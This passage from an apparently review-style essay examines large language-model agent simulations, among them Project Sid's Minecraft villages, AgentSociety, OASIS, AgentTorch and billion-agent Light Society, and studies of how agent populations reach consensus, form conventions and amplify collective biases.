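The other subject was the religion, whose starting point the researchers knew. The priests were described as determined to convert as many people as possible, unable to resist inviting others, and talented at connecting the faith to other people's interests. Ahn and colleagues counted an agent as a direct convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it had said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both groups kept growing for more than two hours. The religion also reached other towns as priests and converts traveled.

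This is a very generous definition of conversion. An agent that answered a priest with "No thanks, I'm not a Pastafarian" would count as a direct convert, and one that suggested spaghetti for dinner would count as an indirect convert. Agents could also move up the scale but never down, so an agent that mentioned the Spaghetti Monster once in the first ten minutes and never again still counted as a convert at the end. The totals could not fall, and the steady growth in converts is partly a product of this counting method.

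The experiment shows that words which began with 20 agents in one town reached agents elsewhere, but not that converts believed in the religion or lived differently. A commenter on Slashdot had made a related point about the launch video, that Minecraft has no mechanism for founding a religion and a player gains nothing by belonging to one. The researchers could have looked for converts that held ceremonies or recruited others after the priests had left. They had some relevant data, since the memes listed by the language model included pasta-themed gatherings.

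### The publicity and the evidence

The main limitation, which Ahn and colleagues acknowledge, is that their agents run on models that have learned from existing human knowledge, so the simulations cannot show democracy, money or systems of communication arising from nothing. The agents also lack strong drives such as survival, curiosity and a wish for community, which the researchers consider necessary for a society to develop by itself.

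The publicity a few weeks earlier had been much less cautious. Yang called Project Sid "the first-ever agent civilization". CryptoSlate's *Entirely AI populated civilization develops priest-led cults in Minecraft* repeated Altera's claims that the agents had set up a market with gems as currency and that a priest had become the most active trader by bribing townsfolk to convert. Tom's Guide's *A company gave 1,000 AI agents access to Minecraft* described what the agents did when "left to their own devices". The number of bribers also grew in the retelling. Slashdot's summary of the launch video mentions one priest, Tom's Guide several "crooked priests", and BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* a few agents who became corrupt and bribed others for influence.

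The results in the technical report include neither the bribes nor the currency. Ahn and colleagues give no count of trades, no prices and no test of whether agents accepted gems in order to spend them later, as they would a currency. The stories may well be true of particular runs. But the example priest in the report started with 16 diamonds, and his description gave him an overwhelming wish to convert people, so a priest like him might easily start giving diamonds away. Minecraft's own computer-controlled villagers trade in emeralds, as many guides to the game mention, so an agent that proposed gems as money was probably drawing on its training data rather than inventing the idea.

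CryptoSlate also described two worlds with different political leaders, one modeled on Donald Trump and the other on Kamala Harris. The agents could amend a shared constitution. According to Yang, agents in the first world passed laws to increase the number of police, while those in the second worked on criminal justice reform and removed the death penalty. Yang called this the first time agents had formed a democracy and governed themselves. But Altera supplied the constitution and the leaders, and the policies are close to what the model's training data would have contained about the two politicians. The technical report includes only the tax experiment, which has controls.

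Yang told Mitchell that during a routine run, Altera's chief technology officer noticed agents planting torches all over the ground, and the team worked out why. Some agents had failed to find certain villagers and told the mayor that those villagers were lost. The mayor decided to organize a search party and told his son. The son, a recent convert to Pastafarianism, proposed combining the search with a religious event that the priest was holding. Guests at this "pasta party" would plant torches to guide the missing villagers home.

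Yang called the episode "completely emergent" and said that Altera had only told the priest to spread his religion and the mayor to run the town. Those instructions explain the religious event and why agents took their worries to the mayor, but not the torches or the decision to merge the two plans. The torches are therefore a fair example of emergence. Nobody counted how often such plans arose and how often they failed, which would have been more informative than a single example.

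The settlements were also not fully autonomous. BBC Science Focus reported that groups of agents fell into endless loops of polite agreement or pursued goals they couldn't reach, and that the company had to add mechanisms to break the cycles. Yang said these were needed to make sure the society "wouldn't collapse". The agents in Smallville were also too agreeable, but in the Minecraft settlements this could stop a whole group from doing anything.

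Altera's launch post, *What is Project Sid?*, described a more basic difficulty. Agents acquired better tools most efficiently when they talked less and concentrated on their own goals, but this focus made them fail at tasks that required them to adjust to one another. Altera compromised by letting agents keep their own goals while paying attention to social influence. The post also mentions a chain of command in which a queen delegated work to managers, who delegated it to workers, and one agent's failure to communicate could misdirect the whole group. The post gives no figures for either observation. Even so, they are more useful than the gem economy to anyone who wants a large group of agents to get something done, because they cover the drawbacks of talking as well as its benefits.

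Altera expected better individual agents to solve such problems. In the post, it predicted that once the agents interacted well enough, there would be a sudden transition to a civilization that would sustain and improve itself. None of the experiments in the technical report shows such a transition. Testing for one would have required running several generations of agents in otherwise identical worlds and comparing what their civilizations achieved on some agreed measure.

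### From villages to spreadsheets

Yang estimated that about half a million people had played with Altera's agents in a trial version by early 2025. Many were disappointed. Yang told BBC Science Focus that an agent would say it wanted to do its own thing, then run away. The agents' independence had been a selling point of the simulations, but players wanted help when they asked for it.

Altera planned a town of agents for Roblox, another game platform, but its business moved toward office work. By the end of 2024 it had adapted its agents to operate ordinary computer programs. Prosus (2025), an investor, reported that they scored 48.45 percent on OSWorld, a test of such skills, nearly double what other leading laboratories had reached at the time. By August 2025 Altera had renamed itself Fundamental Research Labs and raised more than $40 million in total. It had also released Fairies, a desktop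 assistant, and Shortcut, an agent for Excel spreadsheets.

Prosus also wrote that the 1,000 agents of Project Sid had worked together for hours "to complete tasks more effectively than they could individually". Ahn and colleagues report no such comparison. Their 1,000-agent runs overloaded the server, and they used the 500-agent run to measure how words spread between agents, which has no equivalent for an agent working alone.

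Spreadsheets have remained the company's main business. In November 2026 it appointed a chief growth officer to help build AI tools for investors, according to *Fundamental Research Labs Names Brett Caughran Chief Growth Officer* (2026). It is still interested in large groups of agents. Nico Christie, a co-founder, said in PYMNTS's *Is 'Shortcut' the New Excel?* that the company wanted to build a framework for large organizations of agents doing knowledge work, and that this would take many years. In the meantime, Christie (2026), in *The Excel AI Revolution Has Started*, advises Shortcut's customers to use two or three agents to plan a piece of work and another two or three to check it, but to let only one agent at a time change the spreadsheet.

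## 2024 to 2026: simulators of social networks, cities and whole populations

In 2024, 1,000 agents overloaded Project Sid's server. By the middle of 2025, other researchers had reported populations of ten thousand, a million and a billion. At each increase in size, they gave up something that agents like John Lin had, and in the largest run the agents no longer called a language model.

### Ten thousand agents in a city

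Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSociety*, stayed closest to the Smallville design. Their simulator puts more than 10,000 agents in a city with real roads and shops, and every agent calls a language model throughout the day. Suppose an agent wants company on a Friday evening:

1. The program ranks the agent's needs by urgency, from food and rest to company and personal growth. Company is now at the top, so the model plans a meeting with a friend at a café.
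2. The model decides how far the agent will travel, given its age, its stamina and the weather.
3. A formula picks the café.
4. A traffic simulator takes the agent there. The program stores the event and the agent's reaction to it, and the model updates the agent's emotions and attitudes on scales from 0 to 10.

The formula in the third step gives the chance that an agent at *i* goes to place *j*:

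*P*ᵢⱼ = (*S*ⱼ / *D*ᵢⱼᵝ) / Σ (*S*ₖ / *D*ᵢₖᵝ)

Here *S* is a place's attractiveness, *D* is its distance, and β measures how strongly distance deters people. If two equally attractive cafés are 1 and 2 kilometers away and β is 2, the agent goes to the nearer one 80 percent of the time.

Agents communicate through messages, even when they meet in person. Each has a list of relatives, friends and colleagues, each with a closeness score from 0 to 100, and most often messages those with high scores. Piao and colleagues count about 500 interactions per agent per day, but this includes interactions with the environment, such as a trip across town.

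Ordinary code handles traffic, prices, taxes and interest, because a language model makes mistakes in arithmetic and may describe impossible journeys. The drawback is that the city contains only what the programmers wrote. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that their economy has no unemployment or wage bargaining.

### A million accounts, mostly idle

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reached a million agents by leaving most of them idle most of the time. It simulates the social networks X and Reddit in three-minute steps. At each step, the program randomly decides whether each agent is online, using a probability for that hour of the day. For each online agent, it prompts Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with some posts and the agent's profile and memory, and the model chooses among up to 21 actions, such as reposting, commenting or doing nothing. The program saves the results in a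 database that supplies other agents' feeds.

In the million-agent run, an ordinary agent had a 1 percent chance of being active in each of 60 steps, which together represented three hours. About 55 percent of ordinary agents therefore never acted. The run still took up to a week on 24 high-end graphics processors.

An agent perceives others mainly through its feed. The X version mixes popular posts from accounts the agent follows with strangers' posts that match its interests. The Reddit version ranks all posts by a single score:

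*h* = log₁₀(max(|*u* − *d*|, 1)) + sign(*u* − *d*) × (*t* − *t*₀) / 45,000

where *u* and *d* are upvotes and downvotes, *t* is the time of posting in seconds and *t*₀ is a fixed date in the past. Having ten times as many net upvotes helps a post as much as being 12.5 hours newer. A post with more downvotes than upvotes gets a negative score and sinks below the rest.

### Asking once for thousands of people

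Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, simulated 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic by asking a language model about types of people, which they call archetypes. Everyone with the same gender, age band, income band and region belongs to one archetype. They added archetypes to AgentTorch, a software framework for large simulations.

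Each week, the program gives GPT-3.5 a description of each archetype, along with recent case numbers, the length of the pandemic and any stimulus payment, and asks several times whether such a person would go to work. If two out of three answers are yes, every member of the archetype gets a 67 percent chance of working, and the program draws separately for each. One week's decisions for the whole city take 400 calls. Individual agents never call the model or talk to one another. They affect one another by spreading infection at home, at work and elsewhere, and through the case numbers in the next week's prompts.

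An invented example shows how many model calls this saves. Suppose a full agent makes 50 decisions a day, and each takes four model calls, one each for retrieving memories, planning, acting and speaking. An archetype faces the same 50 decisions, and the program queries the model three times about each.

| Population | Full agents | 100 archetypes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000,000 calls a day | 15,000 calls a day |
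| 10 million | 2 billion calls a day | 15,000 calls a day |

AgentTorch can make fewer model calls only because people in the same archetype receive the same prompt. If each agent remembered its own conversations, every prompt would be different and there would have to be as many archetypes as agents. AgentTorch's agents therefore lack the individual histories that led Isabella's guests to come to her party in *Generative Agents*.

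### A billion agents and a lookup table

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces Light Society, a simulator that can combine full language models with distilled surrogates, which are small models trained to imitate a large model's answers. In the billion-agent run, surrogates supplied all the answers.

Before the run, Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the outcomes of about 400,000 encounters for each topic. In each encounter, one agent tried to influence another on a statement such as "The Earth is flat", and the outcome was whether the listener ended up agreeing, disagreeing or neutral. The researchers trained a small neural network on these outcomes and used it to fill a table covering every combination of 10,000 speaker profiles, 10,000 listener profiles and three possible opinions for each. The table has 900 million entries,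 and Gemini generated outcomes for at most one in 2,250 of them.

The network has 200 million influencers and 800 million ordinary agents. In each of 100 rounds, the program picks 1 percent of the influencers and looks up how each one affects the ordinary agents connected to it. Ordinary agents never reply or hear from one another. The billion agents share 10,000 profiles, so about 100,000 agents have each profile.

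Agents exchange no words during the run, which limits what the simulation can explain. In a smaller test with 10,000 agents, the share who agreed with a statement fell and then recovered, both when surrogates supplied none of the answers and when they supplied all of them. Guan and colleagues attribute the recovery to social proof, meaning that neutral agents give in once enough of their neighbors have. But the table's only inputs are two profiles and two opinions. An agent that runs on it can't respond to how many neighbors have changed their minds, so the recovery must have another cause.

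### How the agents compared with people

Yang and colleagues tested their simulation of rumor spread on 198 real posts from Twitter (now X). For each post, they recreated the 100 to 700 users involved, with their profiles, followers and usual hours online, and simulated the first 150 minutes. The simulated curves of spread differed from the real ones by around 30 percent. The number of users who spread a post was about right, but chains of reposts were too short. Much of the accuracy came from the supplied data, since the fit became clearly worse when the researchers made every agent active at every step.

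In their experiment on herd behavior, they gave some of 116,932 real Reddit comments an initial like and others an initial dislike, then let 3,600 agents vote. After an initial like, the agents' scores resembled those in a 2013 experiment with people. After an initial dislike, people tended to correct the score upward, whereas the agents gave more dislikes or fewer likes. If a group of agents like these had to judge its own work, it could vote down a good idea because the first reader disliked it.

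In the polarization experiment, 196 agents discussed whether a successful writer should risk her time on an ambitious novel. Their prompts gave them cautious views, and their advice became more cautious over 80 steps, especially when the model had no safety guardrails. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the agent's first one. This comparison shows that the advice changed, but it can't separate the influence of other agents from changes that would have happened without them.

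In the million-agent run, the same account posted four official news stories and a fabricated version of each. In all four cases, more of the later posts resembled the false version than the true one. Four pairs are too few to tell whether this happened because the stories were false or because they were livelier.

Policy shocks are harder to check, because nobody can observe the same city with and without the policy. Piao and colleagues tested a universal basic income and a hurricane, among other scenarios, and report that the results matched real-world findings. But their simulated economy has no unemployment, so it can't show whether a basic income causes job losses. In the hurricane scenario, the agents know the weather when they choose how far to travel, so they can be expected to stay closer to home.

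Chopra and colleagues compared their agents' willingness to work with official labor figures. The match improved when the prompt mentioned infections and stimulus payments, and changes over time correlated positively in three of New York's five boroughs. When they told the model that the pandemic had lasted 30 weeks longer than it had, fewer agents isolated. They interpreted this as pandemic fatigue, but acknowledged that a model's training data may include events after the simulated period.

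Trust games allow a closer comparison with human experiments. One player receives $10 and can send some of it to a stranger. The amount sent is tripled, and the stranger decides how much to return. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) reported that agents behaved much like people, especially when they ran on GPT-4. Guan and colleagues found that agents with more education sent more money with both models they tested, although the average amounts differed between the models. In the related ultimatum game, where a responder can reject a proposed split and leave both players with nothing, their agents offered 41 percent on average, within the 40 to 50 percent that people usually offer.

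*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is an attempt to predict what each of 1,052 American adults would do, which is harder than resembling people on average. Its first author, Joon Sung Park, had led the Smallville project. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads the transcript, about 6,500 words long, and answers questions as that person. The agents never interact, so they form a panel rather than a society.

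| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Both interview and survey | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interviews clearly helped, but demographic details did hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer. AgentTorch and Light Society build their agents almost entirely from demographic details. In economic games, including the trust game, even the interviews and surveys didn't help: the average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 for people repeating their own choices.

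### Does a larger population change the result?

*YuLan-OneSim* describes a simulator for up to 100,000 agents and claims that this scale makes results more stable and reliable. Guan and colleagues make a similar claim for simulations of a billion agents. In their trust game, the gap between the amounts that younger and older agents sent became more pronounced as the population grew, and the margins of error narrowed. They conclude that large populations amplify demographic effects.

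But each pair plays alone, so a game with a million agents is equivalent to a thousand games with a thousand agents each. Suppose the true gap between the age groups' averages is 20 cents and the amounts sent within each group have a standard deviation of $2. With *n* agents per group, the standard error of the measured gap is 2√(2/*n*) dollars, or 40 cents for 50 agents and 4 cents for 5,000. The gap is easier to detect in the larger run, but its true size is the same.

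The same arithmetic explains most of the stability in the opinion runs. Guan and colleagues repeated a simulation five times and measured how much each opinion's share varied from run to run. With a billion agents, the largest variation was 0.004 to 0.006 percent of the average share. With a million, it was 0.14 to 0.34 percent, or 38 to 56 times as much. Averaging over a thousand times as many agents would by itself reduce the variation by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. The rest of the difference could come from live model calls, which decided half the encounters in the million-agent runs and none in the billion-agent runs.

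Stable results are not necessarily realistic. When the topic was whether humans will build a city on Mars, the surrogate's rate of opinion change differed from Gemini's by 2.5 to 7.1 percentage points, depending on when training stopped. Adding agents doesn't reduce this error or remove the effect of language. On a question about short videos, the listener's opinion changed in 30 percent of encounters in Chinese and 25 percent in French, and the populations ended up with visibly different opinions. A simulation with a billion agents gives a very precise estimate of what the chosen model, surrogate and language imply. Guan and colleagues advise treating the results as hypotheses.

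OASIS provides better evidence that population size can affect agents' answers. Yang and colleagues asked the same 196 agents for advice in populations of 196, 10,196 and 100,196, so the number of answers stayed the same. In larger populations the advice was more varied and more helpful, presumably because the agents had read more varied posts. But the original 196 imitated real X users with large followings, whereas the added agents had invented profiles. Adding copies of the original agents instead would have shown whether numbers or variety changed the advice.

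They also showed agents false statements, such as a claim that Shanghai is a twin city of Atlanta, after giving some of these posts an initial like or dislike. The initial vote made no apparent difference with 100 agents, but with 10,000, posts that started with a dislike drew stronger disagreement. Part of the difference is again due to sample size, since 100 agents wrote only 14 comments per step and 10,000 wrote 1,393. But disagreement also rose overall, which a larger sample alone can't explain. This is probably in part because later agents had more objections to read. The ranking formula may also have contributed, because a post that starts with a dislike ranks lower in the feed and reaches a different audience.

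Of these comparisons, only the one by Chopra and colleagues tested forecasts against real-world data. They allowed about 300 model calls per step, enough to either cover the whole city with archetypes or run 300 full agents. The table gives the mean squared errors of their forecasts.

| Type of agent | Population | Unemployment | Infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
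| Hand-written rules | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| Full agents | 300 | 57.0 | 4,312 |

Chopra and colleagues conclude that scale is crucial, since even simple rules run with a larger population beat the full agents. This makes sense for an epidemic. Each full agent stood for 28,000 New Yorkers, and 300 agents are too few to simulate realistically how a virus spreads among 8.4 million people. But the result doesn't show that a larger group would think or cooperate better. Also running the hand-written rules with 300 agents would have separated the effect of population size from that of agent type.

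The number of contacts each agent has can affect opinions even when the population stays the same. Guan and colleagues placed the same 1,000 agents in several networks for 20 simulated days. In sparse networks, where agents averaged at most about six contacts, the spread of opinions barely changed. With about 54 contacts, opinions moved closer together and became more skeptical. Each message went to all of the speaker's contacts, so these agents also received far more messages.

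### When a formula can replace the agents

If a larger run mainly averages over more agents, most of its model calls may be unnecessary. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) proposes collecting a few hundred to a few thousand decisions from a language model, fitting a formula with two to twelve parameters to them, and using the formula to simulate any number of agents on a laptop. In one test, collecting 3,000 decisions cost $0.44.

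Whether this works depends chiefly on what the agents perceive:

- **One signal for everyone**, such as the inflation rate. Differences between agents cancel out, and the formula's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*.
- **A signal shared within a community.** Suppose 10,000 agents belong to five communities, and each community's feed misrepresents public opinion in its own way. There are only five independent errors to average. Adding agents doesn't help, though adding communities does.
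- **The behavior of neighbors.** The error depends on who is connected to whom, and can grow with the population.

A formula can also fail when agents misread a signal independently. Suppose people stay home if they believe there are more than 100 cases. There are 90, but half the people believe there are 70 and the other half 110. Half of them stay home, while a formula for the average person, who believes there are 90, predicts that nobody will. Itkin shows that the error stops shrinking at a population of roughly

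*N*\* = *v* / *m*²

where *m* is the average error that such misreadings cause and *v* is their variance. For simulated households, this came to about 29 agents for the decision to work and 25,000 for the decision to spend.

Itkin tested the main predictions on 13 sets of answers from models by five developers, and the predictions held for 12 sets. In OASIS, a single formula works for Reddit's shared ranking, but X's interest-based feed needs a separate calculation for each community. In AgentTorch, archetypes are adequate for the decision to isolate, but the spread of infection depends on the contact network. AgentSociety is the hardest case because its agents respond to their contacts and have long memories. A formula for its average agent shows no polarization.

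The number of contacts also matters in Smallville. Itkin used fitted formulas for whether agents pass on an invitation and whether they attend. When each agent had about six acquaintances, an average of 11.4 of the 25 agents heard about the party and 4.5 attended, compared with 13 and 5 in the original simulation. When every informed agent could talk to everyone, all 25 heard. But Itkin had to guess the number of acquaintances and did not rerun any of the original systems with their own models, so the evidence is stronger for the general trends than for particular numbers.

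The proposal also recommends checking whether random decisions produce a pattern before crediting the agents with it. EconAgent, a simulated economy whose model AgentSociety builds on, is well known for reproducing Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall as unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918. When Itkin had households decide by coin flip whether to work, the correlation was −0.998, because the program calculates output almost directly from the number of people working.

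EconAgent's other well-known result, that inflation is lower when unemployment is high, did depend on the agents' decisions. In Itkin's version, this correlation strengthened from −0.29 with 20 agents to −0.86 with 500. The households followed the same formula at every size, so the correlation strengthened because averaging over more households removed noise. It isn't evidence of a law that emerges only in large societies.

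## 2024 to 2026: how large a group can agree?

A simulated city is so complex that it is hard to tell how adding agents affects it. From 2024 on, several teams therefore studied only how agents settle on a common choice, which any large group has to do. Their agents have no homes, jobs or needs. They choose between equally good options, often two random letters, and the researchers check whether they all end up with the same one.

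### Two meaningless letters

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, ran the best-known of these experiments. They released a first version in 2024, and *Science Advances* published the final one in 2026. Half of the agents start out supporting the letter k and the other half z. Each step then works as follows:

1. The program picks one agent at random.
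2. It sends this agent a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the letter each one supports.
3. The prompt calls them "friends" and asks which opinion the agent wants to support. It offers no reward and doesn't mention agreement.
4. The program records the answer and picks another agent.

The agents have no memory, and the list leaves out the agent's own current letter. A round is N steps, so each agent gets one turn per round on average. Models tend to choose some labels over others, especially "Yes" over "No", so the researchers used letters and kept swapping them at random to cancel out any remaining bias.

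They track the group with its average opinion:

*m* = (*N*₊ − *N*₋) / *N*

Here *N*₊ agents support the first option and *N*₋ the second. A 30–20 split among 50 agents gives *m* = 0.2, and a unanimous group gives *m* = 1 or *m* = −1.

In 20 runs with 50 agents each, groups running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo always reached full agreement within ten rounds, while groups running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B groups moved toward full agreement but didn't reach it.

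To explain the difference, the researchers measured how often an agent picks the first option at each value of *m*. For nine of the ten models, one formula fits well:

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly the majority influences an agent. If β is 0, the agent chooses between the two options at random. Facing a 30–20 split, an agent with a β of 1 joins the majority 60 percent of the time, and one with a β of 3 does so 77 percent of the time. Each agent that joins makes the lead larger for the next one, so a small accidental lead can grow until the whole group agrees. Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average direction of the rest. The exception among the ten models was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against a slim majority.

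### Why large groups lose the last few votes

Suppose that all N agents already support the first option, so *m* = 1. The next agent to get a turn defects with probability

1 − *P*(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(2β)) ≈ e^(−2β)

In one round N agents get a turn, so about *N* × e^(−2β) of them defect. The group can stay unanimous for any length of time only if this number is below about 1:

*N* × e^(−2β) < 1, which means β > (ln *N*) / 2

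De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold, in more steps, from the size of the random fluctuations in *m*. The time a group needs to agree grows only with the logarithm of N above the threshold, but exponentially with N below it. The growth is exponential because full agreement then requires an unusually long run of chance changes that brings all the wavering agents to the same opinion together.

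The threshold rises with group size, while for most models β falls as the list of friends gets longer. The critical group size is the point where β drops below the threshold. Above it, agents no longer reach full agreement in any practical time.

| Model | Critical group size | β needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.45 |
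| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not reached at 1,000 | above 3.45 |

In a separate run, 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B faced a series of such decisions, and the program split the group whenever they failed to agree. The splitting continued until the subgroups were small enough to agree. One subgroup of 25 agents agreed quickly.

Unanimity is a demanding standard, though. In a group of 1,000 agents with a β of 3, which is below the threshold of 3.45, only two or three agents dissent at any moment on average. The majority settles where *m* = tanh(β*m*), which has a nonzero solution only when β is above 1, so a group with a β below 1 has no lasting majority. A group above its critical size may therefore be either divided or almost unanimous. Agreement among 997 of 1,000 agents would be enough for a naming style in shared code, but perhaps not for a file format if a single incompatible file stops the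 whole system.

### How firm are the limits?

The results for the largest groups rest on little data. De Marzo and colleagues report agreement times for only three models, averaging five runs for each group size. For GPT-4 Turbo, they made three runs with 500 agents and one with 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's place in the table comes from its measured β, which was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents. The results also depend on the prompt's wording, as two of five versions gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve.

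The researchers also found that the critical size grows roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They compare the results with Dunbar's number, the estimate that a person can maintain about 200 relationships, and conclude that the best models coordinate in larger groups than people do informally. The comparison is loose because Dunbar's number is about keeping track of relationships, whereas these agents read a complete list of votes. Öz (2026) also points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that people coordinate through language, institutions and shared goals, none of which the agents had.

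All ten models date from 2023 and 2024, and Itkin repeated the measurement with newer ones. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even slim majorities without error, however long the list, so Itkin found no limit on group size for them. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9 at every size, and Itkin gives it an infinite critical size as well.

For that last figure, Itkin tests for a stable majority, which requires β to stay above 1, rather than for unanimity. Under De Marzo and colleagues' rule, a constant β of 1.9 gives a critical size of e^3.8, or about 45 agents, yet about 97 percent of a million such agents would support the same option. The difference in standards also explains why Itkin puts GPT-4o's limit at around 900 agents, compared with 80 in the original experiment.

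The two studies disagree about why β falls in larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues asked the models to name the more frequent letter in a nearly even list of 501. GPT-3.5 Turbo got this right 80 percent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, although it was the worst at following a majority of friends. They conclude that β falls because of the social framing, not because the models can't count. Itkin added the vote totals to the prompt, and GPT-4o's β stopped falling. But GPT-4o also did equally well at every group size when Itkin asked only which opinion was more common. Most likely, GPT-4o can compare the votes when asked to, but does so less reliably when asked which opinion it supports. If so, the critical group size depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a designer could raise it with one line of code that reports the vote totals.

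### Conventions that form in pairs

In most groups nobody sees everyone else's choice. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied agents that meet only in pairs. The experiment is a version of the naming game, which researchers had used to study how people arrive at shared words.

In each step, the program picks two of 24 agents at random. Each chooses a name from the same list of ten letters without knowing the other's choice. If the names match, both gain points; otherwise, both lose points. The prompt contains the agent's last five encounters, with both players' choices and the score. It doesn't mention that the players belong to a population, so an agent's only reason to choose a name is to match its current partner.

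A common name still emerged. Several letters were about equally popular at first, and then one quickly took over. Populations of three of the four models had a shared convention by round 15, while Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 needed about as many rounds as smaller ones. The group-wide convention counts as emergent because the designers supplied only the letters and the reward for matching.

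### Bias that a first choice does not reveal

Although the ten letters are equally good, they didn't win about equally often. When the list contained the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A, because single agents overwhelmingly chose A before they had met anyone. When the list left out A, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 had no measurable favorite in their first choice, yet some letters still won far more often than others.

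Ashery and colleagues traced the cause by cutting the list to two names, here M and Q. After one encounter, agents treated the two names alike. They kept their name 99 percent of the time if the names had matched and switched 97 percent of the time if they had not. A preference for M appeared at the third encounter. Agents with one particular history of two failures chose M 85 percent of the time, but agents with the same history with M and Q swapped chose Q only 45 percent of the time. M therefore turned up in more successful encounters, which made agents more likely to use it again.

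Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can arise when individual agents have none. Agents with an empty memory are unbiased, but testing a single agent with certain histories would reveal the asymmetry. The group produces those histories and then compounds their effect.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested every possible history. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can be in only 1,365 different states. They recorded the model's probability of choosing each word in every state, then used those values to simulate populations of up to about 10,000 agents. These agents are surrogates, like those in the billion-agent run of Light Society, but the table of probabilities covers every situation that can occur, and the researchers checked its results against live agents.

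In experiments with eleven pairs of socially loaded words, interaction could strengthen an individual preference, create one where there was none, or reverse it. Llama agents on their own preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Which word a population settles on also depends on the model. Given "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same leanings.

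Apart from a few combinations of model and words, these populations always agreed, whatever their size. Two differences between the experiments may explain the apparent conflict with the idea of a critical group size. First, an agent in the naming game reads about its last five encounters, so its prompt doesn't grow with the population. Second, Flint and colleagues count a population as agreed once 98 percent of recent encounters have succeeded. Agents that could see everyone's choice would meet that standard at any size if their β stayed at about 2.3 or higher.

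### When consensus is a lottery

Population size had a large effect on which word won. With GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" rose steadily:

| Population | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

All the other combinations followed the same pattern when they reached agreement, but the group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000.

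*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) explains how agents with no preference between two names can still come to agree on one. Each agent has to say a single name when its turn comes, so its choice is random. The agent that hears the name treats it as evidence and leans slightly toward it, which makes it a little more likely to say that name to the next agent. In this way, a chance choice can grow into a consensus. Tanaka calls this process memetic drift, after genetic drift, in which a gene spreads through a population by chance. If agents could transmit their exact leanings ("50–50") instead of one name, an evenly balanced population would stay balanced.

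Chance matters less as the population grows. Each message changes one listener's leaning, so it moves the average of *N* agents by an amount proportional to 1/*N*. Over a round of *N* messages, random moves mostly cancel out, and their net effect shrinks as 1/√*N*. A preference that all the agents share moves the average in the same direction with every message, so its effect over a round is the same at any population size. In a large enough population, even a slight shared preference therefore outweighs chance.

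A slightly biased coin behaves similarly. If it lands heads 51 percent of the time, heads will be the majority in only 52 percent of nine-flip runs, but in about 98 percent of 10,001-flip runs. In Tanaka's own test, GPT-4o agents chose either "Dog" or "Cat" to name the same object. The winning name varied from run to run with 8 agents but was consistently "Cat" with 800.

When 800 agents unanimously choose Cat in run after run, the group has only magnified a preference too weak to notice in any one agent. An observer could mistake this for a discovery. Repeating the experiment with the same model can't reveal the mistake, because the same name will win again, but repeating it with a different model might.

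### Stubborn minorities and stronger models

Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a minority could overturn a convention. Once a population had settled on a name, they added agents that always used the other one. The whole population switched if the share of these agents exceeded a threshold, and otherwise ended up in a mixed state. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 percent. For language-model agents, it depended on the model and the name, and it was higher when the collective bias favored the established name.

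Tipping a larger population takes more stubborn agents, but not a larger share. *Indirect tipping* (2026) measured the tipping point in populations of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and found that the percentage required approaches a fixed value as the population grows. If that value were 20 percent, an attacker would need 20 agents in a population of 100 and 2,000 in a population of 10,000. Size therefore offers some protection only if stubborn agents are hard to add.

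In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10 percent of the agents stubborn hardly moved the group's average opinion, but the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 91 to 26 percent for Gemma 2 and from 100 percent to zero for Llama. The study presents this as a departure from models of human opinion, in which a committed minority steers the rest. The 10 percent may also have been below the tipping point, since Ashery and colleagues also saw mixed populations below that point.

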